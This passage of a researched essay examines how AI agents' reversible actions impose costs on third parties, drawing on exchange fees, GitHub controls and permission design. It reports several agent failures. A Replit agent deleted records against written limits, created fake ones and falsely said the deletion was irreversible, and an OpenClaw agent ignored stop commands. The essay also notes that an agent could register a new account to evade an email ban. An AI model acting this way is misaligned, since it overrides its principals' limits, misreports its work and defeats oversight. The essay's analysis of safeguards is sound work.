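The Replit deletion of July 2025, which the agent wrongly said nobody could reverse, is closer to the kind of case where "can it be undone?" works well as a test. The user, Jason Lemkin, who founded the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, had written his main restrictions in capital letters. According to Huang, who relies on a report in Fortune, the agent behaved well enough for eight days. On the ninth it deleted 1,206 records of executives and created four thousand fake user records.

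Lemkin, the agent's principal, had set its limits, lost time to the damage, and had every reason to notice it and complain. Restoring the data from saved checkpoints therefore repaired most of the harm, apart from his lost time and his trust in the product. The executives listed in the database apparently lost nothing. If the agent had also emailed them, restoring the database would not have undone the effects of those emails.

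Huang describes a similar case, in which a researcher at Meta asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete but not to act until she approved. The agent began deleting emails in bulk and ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone, so she had to end the process by hand. Both incidents are alarming failures of control, but the principal bore the main loss in each, so neither is good evidence of costs to other people.

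### Losses that nobody reports

Documented cases outside software are scarce. CJ Combs described scheduling and cleaning-company agents to IT Brew, but he was guarding against errors he foresaw, not reporting ones that had happened. He said that overwriting a correct record at the cleaning company could affect payouts, so someone might receive the wrong amount before an employee restored the record. The AI Village emails come closest to a documented case outside software, because the recipients included charities and craft bloggers as well as programmers.

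This scarcity is weak evidence of how common such losses are. The known cases came to light because they left unusually good traces. GitHub keeps its discussions public, AI Village publishes its agents' logs, and Shambaugh and Pike both had an audience. A restaurant that receives a booking and then a cancellation can't see the agent's logs, may not know that an agent was involved, and has lost too little to write about.

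Even AI Village's logs don't show how most recipients reacted. The known complaints about its hundreds of emails came from three famous programmers. The other recipients may have been pleased, indifferent or mildly annoyed, and an operator who counted complaints could not tell which. Amazon's statement that no customer got in touch has the same limitation. Counting complaints works fairly well when one person loses a database, but it will miss most of the harm when five hundred people lose a minute each.

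### What the operators changed

| Incident | Permission at the time | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | Open pull requests, reply and blog without asking | The operator told the agent to "act more professional"; it later stopped being active on GitHub |
| AI Village | Use email, with no rule against writing to strangers | A ban on unsolicited email, then on pull requests and comments on GitHub; later, approval by staff before an agent contacts someone new |
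| AWS | A role that Amazon says someone had misconfigured | Safeguards including mandatory peer review for access to live systems |
| Replit | Work on the user's database, within limits the user had written | The agent now searches Replit's documentation, so that it can tell users correctly whether they can restore data |

Replit's change helps users find the undo function, which is the right remedy when the user bears the loss. Amazon's peer review adds a second engineer, who might object to a deletion that would disrupt customers' service for half a day.

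The matplotlib operator changed the least. They commented on the agent's tone but did not change its permissions. They kept it running for six days after the attack, and it continued to submit code to other projects. In one comment, the agent said it had been told not to "waste tokens arguing" with maintainers (tokens are the units of text that AI companies usually charge for). Shambaugh warns that the comment is confused and deserves little weight. If it is accurate, the operator was concerned about their own bill rather than the maintainers' time.

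AI Village's first response was a blunt rule that also blocked some useful work. The agents had begun preparing contributions to open-source projects instead of emails, and the ban on pull requests stopped those contributions. A member of the public then made a suggestion that led the agents to build a prototype website where people could ask for help, with consent boxes and a limit on the number of requests. The agents asked Binksmith to approve it but had no answer by the end of the day.

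AI Village's later, more precise rule requires an agent to request approval before it contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for people, according to the project's FAQ. The request must state the recipient and the content. Staff approve only messages they expect to provide substantial value to the recipient. They introduced the system after seeing that agents often overestimated this value or ignored it. Agents may reply without approval to anyone who wrote to them first.

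This is the only change that makes the affected party's interest the test. The approver works for the operator, as with most approval prompts, but has to judge whether the recipient would benefit rather than whether the principal wants the message sent. This addresses a weakness in Yan's experiment, where most participants approved a call that took up a stranger's time. The rule is practical for a research project with a few more than 15 agents, but staff at a company whose agents send thousands of messages a day would soon tire of reading them. It also depends partly on agents obeying it. Willison pointed out about the earlier ban that an agent with free use of a computer could register for another email account.

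## Limits and charges set by those who receive automated actions

AI Village's approval rule protects strangers only because the operator chose to adopt it. Recipients can also set their own rules, which apply whether or not an agent's operator cares about strangers. When such a rule starts on a known date, researchers can treat its introduction as a natural experiment. Stock exchanges provide the best-measured cases, because they have dealt with fast automated traders for years and record every message those traders send.

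### Orders that traders place and cancel

A *limit order* is an offer to buy or sell shares at a stated price. It waits in a public list, the *order book*, until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. If the trader cancels, the exchange and everyone who follows its prices have to process both the order and the cancellation. When the Oslo exchange announced a fee in 2012, its chief executive said that a trader generally pays nothing for entering a disproportionate number of orders, while the whole market bears the indirect costs.

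Many cancelled orders serve a purpose. *Market makers* are firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, earning the difference, called the *bid-ask spread*. This lets other people trade whenever they like. When news arrives, a market maker has to cancel and replace its offers quickly, or someone will accept them at an outdated price. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) cites research finding that market makers sent over 80% of high-frequency traders' orders in one Nordic market. Some traders flood the order book to mislead others or slow them down, but a charge on every message falls on market makers as well.

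A *message fee* is a charge for each order, change or cancellation that a trader sends to an exchange. An *order-to-trade ratio* is the number of orders a trader sends divided by the number of trades completed, and the exchange charges for orders above some threshold. With a threshold of 70, a trader who completes 10 trades can send 700 orders before this charge applies.

Three markets introduced charges of this kind in 2012.

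| | Canada, April | Borsa Italiana (Milan), April | Oslo, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | About $0.00022 per message, an amount traders learned only afterwards | €0.01 to €0.025 per order above 100 per trade, up to €1,000 per firm per day | 0.05 kroner per message above 70 per trade |
| Period | Monthly | Daily | Monthly |
| Exemptions | Some for registered market makers | None for any type of order | Orders left unchanged for over a second, and changes that improve the price or volume on offer |

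### What the three charges did

Canada's charge came from IIROC, which monitors share trading there and recovers its costs from the industry. It had previously based its fees on trading alone. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared March with April 2012 for 248 companies. Messages fell by about 30%, and bid-ask spreads widened by 9%. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) also found that high-frequency traders' messages fell, by about 20%.

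Malinova and colleagues classed 94 of 3,516 trader identifiers as message-intensive, and these sent about 82% of all messages. These traders did 74% of their trading through waiting offers, as market makers do. On average, each sent 250,000 messages a day, which would cost about $55 at the new rate. The researchers think traders reacted so strongly to such a small charge because they could not predict it. Each trader's share of the bill depended on how many messages everyone else sent.

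It is less clear who paid for the wider spreads. The 2013 draft found no significant change in the spreads that small investors paid when they traded immediately. In the revised version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2018), Malinova and colleagues report that market-wide spreads widened by 13% and that small investors paid spreads 9% larger. The 2013 draft adjusts for swings in the US stock market but has no comparison group that was exempt from the fee, so another event in April could explain part of the change.

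The Italian study by Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian companies with 51 similar ones elsewhere in the eurozone, over the two months before and the two months after the fee began. The value of shares on offer fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% across the five best price levels. Price impact, the amount by which a trade moves the price, rose by around 45%. The bid-ask spread did not change. Traders could have moved to rival exchanges that had no fee, but the amount on offer fell across all the exchanges combined. Not all economists accept this result, and another analysis of the fee found no meaningful effect on how easily people could trade.

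The Italian firms also reacted more strongly than the size of the fee would suggest. A firm reached the €1,000 maximum after at most 100,000 excess orders in a day and could then send more at no further charge. The regulator's researchers found that the average ratio fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less, and that the fee then raised almost no revenue. Friederich and Payne suspect that the few firms affected feared harsher measures from the regulator, which had asked for the fee.

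*Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2017) found no significant worsening in the cost or ease of trading in Oslo. It also concludes that traders cut their order-to-trade ratios. Where a trader's ratio for a particular share was above 50 in May, it had fallen by an average of 36% by September. But extreme values tend to drift back towards normal anyway, and ratios that had been below 50 rose by an average of 54% over the same months. The fall in the ratio was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the shares most likely to be affected with the rest.

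### Why the findings differ

Jørgensen and colleagues credit the exemptions. When a market maker moves both of its prices up, its new offer to buy is better than the old one and so is exempt, which means only about half of its updates count towards the limit. In a quiet market its offers also last longer than a second and don't count at all. Milan counted every order and did so daily, so a firm could not make up for a busy day later in the month. In Canada, uncertainty about the charge probably made traders more cautious than the charge itself would have.

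This explanation is plausible, but Oslo's fee may have changed traders' behaviour less. In May, only 64 of the 2,375 combinations of trader and share that the researchers followed had a ratio above 50. If few traders had to send fewer orders, the fee would have done little damage. The studies don't show whether Oslo's fee was well designed or just weak. Jørgensen and colleagues also describe the Italian study, by Friederich and Payne, as finding spreads 15% wider, but that paper reports no change, so the contrast with Oslo is in the amount on offer and the price impact.

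All three studies focus on trading costs and do not estimate how much processing the charges spared exchanges and other traders. They are good evidence that a charge on cheap, cancellable actions can suppress useful ones, but they can't show whether the charges did more harm than good.

### The European rule on unexecuted orders

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017) set standards for a similar ratio across the EU. The UK has a copy of the rule in the handbook of its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA's *Article 2 Obligation to calculate the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions* requires trading venues to work out the ratio for each member and each financial instrument. They must do so at least at the end of every trading session, in both of the ways that the FCA's *Article 3 Methodology* defines:

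by number: (number of orders / number of transactions) − 1

by volume: (volume of orders / volume of transactions) − 1

A trader scores zero on both measures if each order leads to one complete trade. A member breaches the limit by exceeding the maximum on either measure in a single instrument.

The two measures detect different behaviour. Suppose a trader's nine orders for 100 shares each all go through, and it cancels a tenth order for a million shares. The ratio is only 0.11 by number but about 1,111 by volume. Limits on AI agents have a similar gap if they count only actions, because they count a message to a thousand people the same as a message to one.

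The rule leaves open how high the maximum should be. In 2021 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, proposed a single regime for each asset class. FESE (2021), the European exchanges' association, objected that the maximum should depend on factors such as the system capacity of each venue and member. A recipient usually knows best how much it can handle, but exchanges also have a commercial reason to want flexibility, because the traders who send the most messages bring them business. Volunteer software maintainers rarely have this commercial reason to be lenient.

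### GitHub's controls on pull requests

Software projects began to get comparable tools in 2026. In February, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* listed a new setting that lets a project accept pull requests only from its collaborators, or turn them off entirely. Unlike GitHub's older "interaction limits", which were temporary, the new setting can stay on indefinitely, but it blocks careful strangers as well as careless ones.

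In June, GitHub added a less drastic option that lets a project cap how many pull requests each person without *write access* (permission to change the project directly) may have open at once. Someone who reaches the cap must close a pull request or have one merged before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust from the cap, and draft pull requests do not count toward it.

GitHub says that pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit. Otherwise, a person could get ten allowances by running ten agents. GitHub also expects that people will choose their best work when they can submit only a few pull requests at a time.

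The cap limits how many pull requests a person can have open at once, but not how many they can submit over time. Closing a pull request immediately frees a slot, even if a maintainer has spent half an hour reading it. If the cap is three and each pull request stays open for six hours, roughly the median for those that maintainers called slop, one person could submit 12 a day. An agent that quickly withdraws its own work could submit many more. The Italian fee did not have this weakness, because cancelled orders still counted.

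The cap also applies to each project separately. GitHub acknowledges that this doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests across hundreds of projects, and is exploring controls that would. GitHub also plans a similar cap on issues, and automatic exemptions from the limits for contributors such as those whose work the project has merged before.

GitHub has published comments from three maintainers who welcome the cap, but no figures on its effect. Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project says the cap has helped the team want to review pull requests again. That is encouraging, but GitHub chose the comments for a post promoting the feature. A proper test would compare review time and accepted contributions between projects that adopted the cap and similar projects without it.

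### Curl stops paying for reports

In January 2026, the curl project stopped paying for reports of security flaws. Each AI-generated report had taken hours to validate, according to GitHub. Baltes and colleagues write that false reports then largely stopped, while accurate AI-assisted reports continued.

The first result is what one would expect if people had been gambling on a payout. A false report took little effort to produce, so even a small chance of payment made it worth sending. But AI tools also improved between January and October, and better tools may invent fewer flaws. Without a similar project that kept paying, nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to ending the payments.

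The second result suggests that money was not the only motive. GitHub points out that a contributor may also gain visibility, or credit for a CVE (an entry in the public register of security flaws). Removing payment leaves those rewards in place and takes income from careful researchers, who may spend days confirming a real flaw.

### What projects' AI policies require

Other projects have adopted written policies on AI use. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, Hora and Robbes looked for such policies in the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub (a star is roughly a bookmark) and found them in 118. Of these policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% required a person to be involved. A later analysis of 281 policies found a similar pattern.

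Most of these projects therefore accept AI help on conditions. An operator whose agent contributes to software should have it look for a policy first, but it would find none in almost nine out of ten of even the most popular projects. Maintainers may have no policy because they never needed one or never had time to write one, so its absence does not mean they are happy to receive an agent's work.

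There is some evidence that policies change behaviour. Chen and colleagues, also cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that projects with explicit policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion in reviews. The policies may not have caused this difference, because projects that write them may already have had more engaged maintainers. It is also unclear whether policies reduce reviewers' work, since richer discussion may mean that reviewers spend more time on each contribution.

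A written policy is also easy to ignore. Few contributors whose work maintainers called slop had disclosed at the outset that they used AI. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had opened its pull request in a project that already required a person who understood the code, and a maintainer still had to read enough to see that the rule applied.

### Comparing the measures

The table combines the evidence above with inference, particularly about evasion, which researchers have hardly studied in software projects.

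| Measure | What it mainly deters | Useful actions it can block | How people can evade it | Cost to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on open requests | One person filling one project's queue | Several good fixes sent together | Closing and resubmitting, extra accounts, spreading work over many projects | Low for a first contribution |
| Charge per action | Actions worth little to the sender | Actions worth more to others than to the sender | Moving to a recipient that does not charge | High for anyone who has little money or cannot predict the bill |
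| Removed reward | Work sent only in the hope of payment | Careful work that depends on payment | Seeking credit or visibility instead | Loss of a way to earn money from a first success |
| Disclosure | Little by itself, but it helps reviewers sort | Good AI-assisted work, if reviewers distrust the label | Saying nothing | Low to comply, but candour may bring a colder reception |
| Identity or invitation | Strangers and throwaway accounts | One-off fixes from outsiders | Submitting an agent's work through a trusted account | High, since a newcomer has nobody to vouch for them |

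Identity requirements are the strictest measure short of closing the project to outsiders. Vouch, a system built by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, requires a trusted maintainer to vouch for contributors before they can take part. Ghostty, a terminal program, is moving to invitation-only contributions and requires discussion before it accepts code. This discussion also takes maintainers' time, but probably less than reviewing an unwanted change.

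Such rules exclude many people, although each contributes little. Pinto and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but only 1.7% of the commits. A project could therefore turn away about half its contributors and lose little code in the short run. It may lose more later, because some regular maintainers presumably began with one small fix. In another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, about 30% of surveyed people whose pull requests were rejected said the experience demotivated them or discouraged them from trying again.

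A disclosure rule could penalise honesty if reviewers judged contributions more harshly because of the label. Reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey did not reject changes just because AI had written them. Their willingness to go ahead depended on matters such as scope, testing and ownership. But a contributor who fears harsher judgement still has a reason to conceal AI use. Disclosure works best when it directs a contribution to suitable checks and does not count against it.

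Projects can also require effort instead of money. GitHub recalls that contributors who sent code by mailing list had to subscribe, learn the project's customs and format the change correctly. This filtered out people with little interest, but also some with a great deal to offer. GitHub is now considering a rule that each pull request must link to an existing issue. Finding the right issue might take a newcomer half an hour and an agent a few seconds, so the rule may deter newcomers more than agents. An effort requirement protects reviewers only if it makes the submission easier to review or asks for something that an agent cannot easily produce.

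### How far the market evidence applies to AI agents

Some lessons from the exchanges probably carry over. In Canada, a small minority of senders produced most of the messages, and agents make the same concentration possible elsewhere. Where that happens, limits on the heaviest users can remove much of the load without affecting most people. Automated senders can also respond quickly to a charge because their owners can program them to account for it. An operator could likewise program its agents to account for each recipient's limits if it knew them.

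Limits are likely to be more beneficial when people have to handle the automated actions. An exchange's computers process a cancelled order in a fraction of a second, while a maintainer might spend ten minutes on a review. If the maintainer's time is worth an illustrative $30 an hour, that review costs $5, more than 20,000 times Canada's charge per message.

A charge on agents' withdrawn actions may have smaller side effects than charges in financial markets. Market makers cancel orders to keep their prices current, which benefits other traders, but recipients seldom gain anything when an agent cancels a meeting or abandons a pull request. The market studies are therefore weak evidence that such a charge would do similar damage. They are better evidence about a charge on everything an agent sends, since that would also discourage the corrections and fixes that recipients want.

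Oslo's exemption for orders that last more than a second would work badly for agents. An order cancelled within a second gives other traders almost no chance to accept it, but their computers still have to process it. People react far more slowly. If an agent moves a meeting and moves it back within a second, probably nobody has rearranged their afternoon, but if it waits an hour, several attendees may have. A charge based on people's lost time would therefore exempt the fastest reversals and apply to slower ones.

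A ratio would need a different threshold too. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests that they called slop, about one in 162. A limit of 70 pull requests per merge would let an agent waste a lot of reviewers' time before it paid anything. An agent might also improve its ratio with trivial successes, such as correcting spelling mistakes. Oslo guarded against the equivalent by ignoring completed orders worth less than 500 kroner.

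The biggest obstacle is knowing whom to charge. Exchanges deal with registered members, and Canadian rules give every client with direct access a unique identifier. IIROC billed the brokers and exchanges, which could pass the charge on to their busiest clients. GitHub can count pull requests by account, though one person may have several accounts. Attendees of a moved meeting have no such intermediary. They may not know that an agent sent the notice, and they have no way to bill anyone for their eight minutes. Limits set by recipients therefore work best where one organisation controls access, and they protect people much less when an agent contacts them directly.

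## Designing permission and escalation rules that count costs to others

People an agent contacts directly depend mostly on the rules that developers and operators write. Published guidance covers permanent damage more than the time other people can lose to reversible actions.

### What developers and public bodies prescribe

In its 2023 paper on governing agents, OpenAI said that actions a user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. It also suggested that agents default to the least disruptive way of reaching a goal, and that they stop periodically until a person reauthorises them. The periodic stop was an early measure similar to the action budget.

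OpenAI's paper comes closest to connecting reversibility with other people's interests in an example about a scheduling agent. The agent has invited two of the five people needed for a business meeting when its user shuts it down. OpenAI proposes that the agent prepare a script beforehand to tell those two that it has stopped and the meeting may not happen. Deleting the calendar entry would restore the record, but without the message the two people could still turn up. The paper leaves open how an outsider could tell a user that their agent was causing harm, and when an outsider might have the right to stop it.

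OpenAI later put part of this into the rules for its own models. Under the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), models should take extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Moving a meeting could count either way, because the calendar change is easy to reverse but the emailed notices are not. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI expects an agent to fill in missing details itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that an update on 29 October 2026 gave clearer guidance on side effects, so the wording may since have changed.

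Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models discusses how Claude should help three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users. When an agent moves a meeting, the attendees usually don't belong to any of these groups.

In July 2026 Microsoft recommended that operators require extra approval before an agent deletes data, exports it or changes access rights. It also advised them to check what an agent's permissions allow in combination and to rehearse recovering from common failures, including "bulk ticket creation gone wrong". Creating tickets is reversible, but it can still burden other people because staff may open the tickets before anyone deletes them. Microsoft does not list it among the actions that need extra approval.

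Rules from public bodies are broader. Shi and DiFranzo describe the EU's AI Act as setting separate duties for technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. The oversight duty applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, so it would not normally cover a calendar agent. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* covers managing the risks of agents throughout design, deployment and use. Shi and DiFranzo suggest a practical test for all such commitments. If an organisation claims human oversight, someone must be able to intervene before the consequence that matters. In the case of the moved meeting, someone must be able to stop the change before the notices go out.

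*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the Australian government, does connect reversibility with effects on others, through the term *cross-boundary irreversibility*. When the agents of two organisations agree a deal, one organisation may respond by shipping goods, setting aside stock or committing its own subcontractors. The other can do little to reverse these responses, which makes the deal hard to undo. The report's examples are commercial deals and leaked data, and the term would have to be broadened to cover eight minutes of an attendee's time.

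### Admission rules based on whose boundary an action crosses

The same command can be harmless or intrusive depending on where its result ends up. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) therefore proposes a four-step process in which software takes the destination into account before letting an action run.

1. The software attaches a set of facts to the proposed action. They cover the destination (its type, who can see it, who owns it and which organisation it belongs to), the account and program the agent is using, whether the action writes to an outside system, whether it carries sensitive data, how reversible it is, and whether an approval could still stop it.
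2. It uses those facts to allow the action, simulate it first, send it to a person or block it.
3. It records what the agent assumed, and holds the action if a person has to approve it.
4. Once the action has run, or someone has refused it, the software records the outcome so that a reviewer can later reconstruct the decision.

Designers can easily overlook whether a reviewer can still stop an action. Some systems can pause an agent before it affects anything, while others detect an action only after it has happened. In the second kind, a record marked "reviewed" does not mean that the review protected anyone from the action's effects.

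Wang tested the method on 96 simulated actions, each with a known correct decision. With all the facts available, the software decided all 96 correctly. Without the facts about destinations and boundaries, it decided 84 correctly, and the number it sent to a person fell from 28 to 16. Both numbers fell by 12, so the mistakes may all have been actions the software should have sent to a person. But this is a company's test of its own system on a private benchmark, and the perfect score may mean only that the benchmark follows the same rules as the software.

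A pull request to a stranger's project would stand out under this method because the destination is public and belongs to someone else, but an internal meeting would not, because everything stays inside one company. The facts also leave out how many people will see a change and how much of their time it will take. An operator could add at least the number of people, which software can often read from an invitation list before the agent acts.

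### Recovery planned by consequence

Shi and DiFranzo argue that operators should plan an undo around an action's consequences, rather than as a command that reverses another command, which is the usual approach. Before deployment, the operator lists the effects of each kind of action, including downstream ones, and decides whether each effect is reversible, compensable, possible to pause or irreversible. It then chooses a remedy for each effect. Restoring a saved copy, cancelling within a time limit, retracting a message, withdrawing access and handing the problem to a person solve different problems. The less repairable an effect is, the more evidence and independent review the operator should require before allowing the action.

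For the moved meeting, a plan of this kind might look as follows.

| Consequence | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The calendar shows the wrong time | Move the entry back |
| A notice is waiting unread | Withdraw it, if the mail system allows |
| An attendee has read the notice | Send one message that states which time now stands |
| An attendee has rearranged other plans | Have a person ask which time now suits them |

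The command "move the meeting back" deals only with the first row, and may send everyone a second notice as well.

Such plans seem rare in public documents. Shi and DiFranzo found that only 2 of the 63 they examined clearly described recovery. Many of the rest mentioned snapshots, retries or handoffs without specifying which effects these would repair. A retry can make things worse by, for example, sending a second email to someone who did not want the first.

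### A way for outsiders to object

A recovery plan is of little use if the operator never learns that something went wrong. Shi and DiFranzo propose a way for people who had no part in setting the agent to work to report problems and seek a correction. It starts with an action identifier that the affected person can quote without access to the agent's software. The person would see a short record of the agent's actions involving them, whose authority it claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. The organisation would name a reviewer, state the possible remedies and keep the evidence long enough for the person to discover the problem and respond.

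The affected person should not get the agent's full log, because they do not need it and it may contain other people's private information. For example, a colleague disputing the new meeting time does not need to read the principal's messages about a medical appointment.

The only clear example of such a route in the 63 documents came from general work on designing AI that people can contest, not from a description of an agent system. The idea is sensible for serious errors, such as a cancelled ticket or a changed record, but for small losses it has the same weakness as liability.

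A lighter version might work better for those. The notice could include a link that lets an attendee reply "this time is difficult for me" or "ask me before moving my meetings". Replying would take a few seconds and give the operator information it otherwise lacks about how its agent's actions affect other people. But an operator should not treat silence as agreement.

### Cancellation windows between organisations

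Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent may spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. While the agent is negotiating, its principal realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

The report suggests two safeguards. Both agents would first state the agreed terms in a standard form that each principal could easily check. The deal would then take effect only after a *clearance period*, during which either principal could intervene.

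Withdrawing the agent's authority after the deal would not be enough. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes as a general rule that withdrawing authority prevents new actions but does not cancel a purchase or promise that another party has already accepted. This protects the seller, who relied in good faith on the agent's agreement.

A clearance period can shift costs onto the other side. While the buyer's principal decides, the seller cannot safely promise the same servers to anyone else. If buyers can withdraw freely, they have an incentive to have their agents agree to several deals and keep only the best. The clearance period is fairer if both sides hold off on preparations, if it is short, or if the buyer pays for the hold.

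Reid and colleagues assign clearance periods to the shared platform because one company cannot impose them on another. But an operator can delay what its own agent sends. If the calendar agent held its notices for ten minutes, the principal could catch a mistake before anyone read about it. This is the same idea as holding messages in *Cordon*. Attendees would also hear about correct changes ten minutes later, so the agent should probably not wait when the meeting is about to start.

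### Exempting messages to other people

Some users of Claude Code's auto mode use a simpler rule. Evan Magnussen, a platform engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, says in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) that his only change to the default settings was to stop auto mode from approving actions that communicate with other people, such as sending Slack messages and emails.

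Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding except work that involves other teams. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he switches to manual approval and checks each review before it goes out.

These are two people's habits, reported by the company that sells the product, and neither is evidence of a company-wide policy. Magnussen explains that he dislikes Claude acting on his behalf when he communicates with another person, which may be more about how he comes across than about the recipient's time. The effect on the recipient is similar either way, because a person has read the message before it takes up anyone else's attention.

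This rule partly answers the objection that counting costs to others would mean more prompts and therefore more approval fatigue. Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a prototype that automatically approved about 90% of pending actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. If most of an agent's actions are private edits and tests, an operator can let those run without prompts and give more attention to the few that reach other people. For an agent whose whole job is sending messages, the rule would produce a prompt for nearly every action, so the operator would need a budget or an agreed policy instead.

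### Who has the right to say yes

The principal usually answers a permission prompt, but some decisions belong to someone else. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied agents that serve a whole team in a shared chat. Suppose the agent has promised Alice to book a room once her agenda is final, and a colleague then says "don't bother". The researchers argue that only Alice, someone she has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the agent from that promise. Seniority alone does not give anyone that right.

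Six models were tested in scripted conversations. Without a policy on who could cancel a promise, two of the larger models dropped it in 89% and 83% of runs after a colleague directly told them to. With a one-paragraph policy, both checked with the person who had made the original request. Their overall accuracy rose from 35% to 63% and from 50% to 81% under a strict standard that also required telling that person about certain changes.

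The smaller models tended to make the opposite mistake. They acknowledged that the person had cancelled, then carried out the task anyway a few turns later. The policy did little to fix this, but having the agent keep a list of its promises and their status stopped the mistake in four of the five models that Wei and colleagues tested with the list. In one model, adding the list to the policy raised accuracy from 49% to 83%. An operator should therefore treat knowing who may decide and remembering what they decided as separate problems, and address both.

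Reversing a cancellation also caused problems. Without a policy, when the requester had cancelled and a bystander said to go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the bystander in at least two-thirds of runs.

The study covers only people to whom the agent has promised something. It leaves out an attendee who was promised nothing but may still lose an afternoon, and a maintainer whom the agent has never contacted. The simulated requester always answered the agent's first question, but a real one might be busy, and each question would take some of their time.

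### Five questions before an agent acts

An operator could combine the evidence and proposals described so far into a procedure of five questions, though nobody has tested it.

1. *Who will notice or react before an undo?* Count the people who will receive a notice, see the change or start work because of it. If there are none, and the principal alone can restore the earlier state, the agent may act freely.
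2. *Can the principal alone restore the state?* Check that a saved copy exists, that the agent has the authority to restore it, that no deadline will have passed and that nobody has built on the change. If any of these fails, the agent asks first, unless it has a budget for a known, bounded cost.
3. *What residue is likely?* Multiply the number of people by a rough figure for the minutes each will lose. Private information and other matters of people's rights need separate treatment, because a time budget cannot make up for a disclosure.
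4. *How often will this repeat?* Add the minutes to a total shared by all the agents working for the same principal, and ask before the total exceeds the budget.
5. *Who should be asked?* The principal decides whether the action is worth doing. Anyone to whom the agent owes a promise decides whether to release it. A group whose members are affected often can agree on a rule once, instead of answering a question each time.

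A rough estimate of the costs to strangers is often enough to answer the third question, even though an agent cannot know them precisely. For example, an agent that can count seven recipients can infer that the cost of a mistake would probably exceed the calendar agent's threshold of 8 minutes. The operator can start with a standard estimate for each kind of action and correct it when recipients object. Estimates will be least accurate for strangers, who differ most and complain least, so a cautious operator would set those estimates high.

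The table applies the questions to four actions. The meeting estimates are the illustrative ones used earlier, and the ten minutes for a pull request is a rough assumption.

| | Editing a private draft | Moving the eight-person meeting | Opening a pull request on a stranger's project | Making a refundable hotel booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will notice or react? | Nobody, if only the principal can open it | Up to seven attendees | Maintainers, often volunteers | Hotel staff, and guests who find the room taken |
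| Can the principal alone restore the state? | Yes, from a saved copy | The calendar, but not people's plans | They can close it, but not give back reading time | They can cancel on the hotel's terms, until the deadline |
| What residue is likely? | None | 10 minutes of other people's time if the move is correct, 40 if it is wrong | Perhaps 10 minutes, and more if the purpose is unclear | Some staff time, and perhaps an empty room |
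| How often will it repeat? | Repeats do no harm while the file stays private | The minutes add up across a team's agents | The minutes add up across projects and agents | An agent may hold several rooms for one trip |
| Who should be asked? | Nobody | The team, once, for a general rule; the principal when the budget runs out; any client before a move | The principal, who should read the change; the project, through its policy or an issue | The principal, before payment |
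| Permission | Act freely | Act within a shared budget, after holding the notices briefly | Prepare the change freely, but ask before opening the request | Ask first, and hold one booking at a time |

These questions give the same result as a plain reversibility test for the private draft. They are stricter for the meeting, which could fall into class R1 if the operator ignored the notices, and for the pull request, which financial firms' draft classes label reversible. The answers can change, so if the principal shares the draft with a colleague, the agent has to go through the questions again before its next edit.

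According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), ChatGPT's agent already requires the user to review the merchant, items, total and card and authorise the payment before it pays for purchases such as hotel rooms. This is a good safeguard for the user's money, but a user who knows that a room is refundable may still approve three bookings and cancel two the night before. The procedure therefore also limits how many bookings the agent may hold.

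### Escalating when an undo would erase later work

The answer to the second question can change by the time someone wants to undo the agent's action. If a colleague has edited the file since the agent did, a guarded undo leaves the file as it is, but the operator still has to decide who deals with the mistake.

Shi and DiFranzo say that a handoff is of little use unless the operator has specified what triggers it, who receives it, what evidence they get and what stops in the meantime. For a shared file, the trigger would be any edit made after the agent's own. The decision should normally go to the colleague who made that edit, because they know what their work depends on. They should see the original, the agent's version and the current file, since a summary written by the agent may repeat its mistake. The undo should wait until they answer.

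The agent could save the colleague work by preparing a merged version that removes its own change and keeps theirs. If they don't reply, the safer default is to leave their work alone and attach a visible warning to the mistaken passage. If the mistake is urgent, such as a wrong price on a page customers are reading, whoever is responsible for the page could take it offline without deleting anything and settle the contents later.

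### Telling people what happened

Notices take time to read, so notifying everyone of every change would add to the burden the rules are meant to reduce. A person needs a notice if they might act on the changed state or could reasonably want to object. If the agent reverses a change before anyone has seen it, a notice about the reversal does more harm than good.

A useful notice to an attendee would include the meeting's new time, the fact that an agent moved it, the person the agent acted for, and the identifier the attendee needs to object. Saying that an agent acted makes the attendee less likely to blame the organiser. If the agent has moved the meeting twice, one message with the final time is easier to follow than two conflicting ones.

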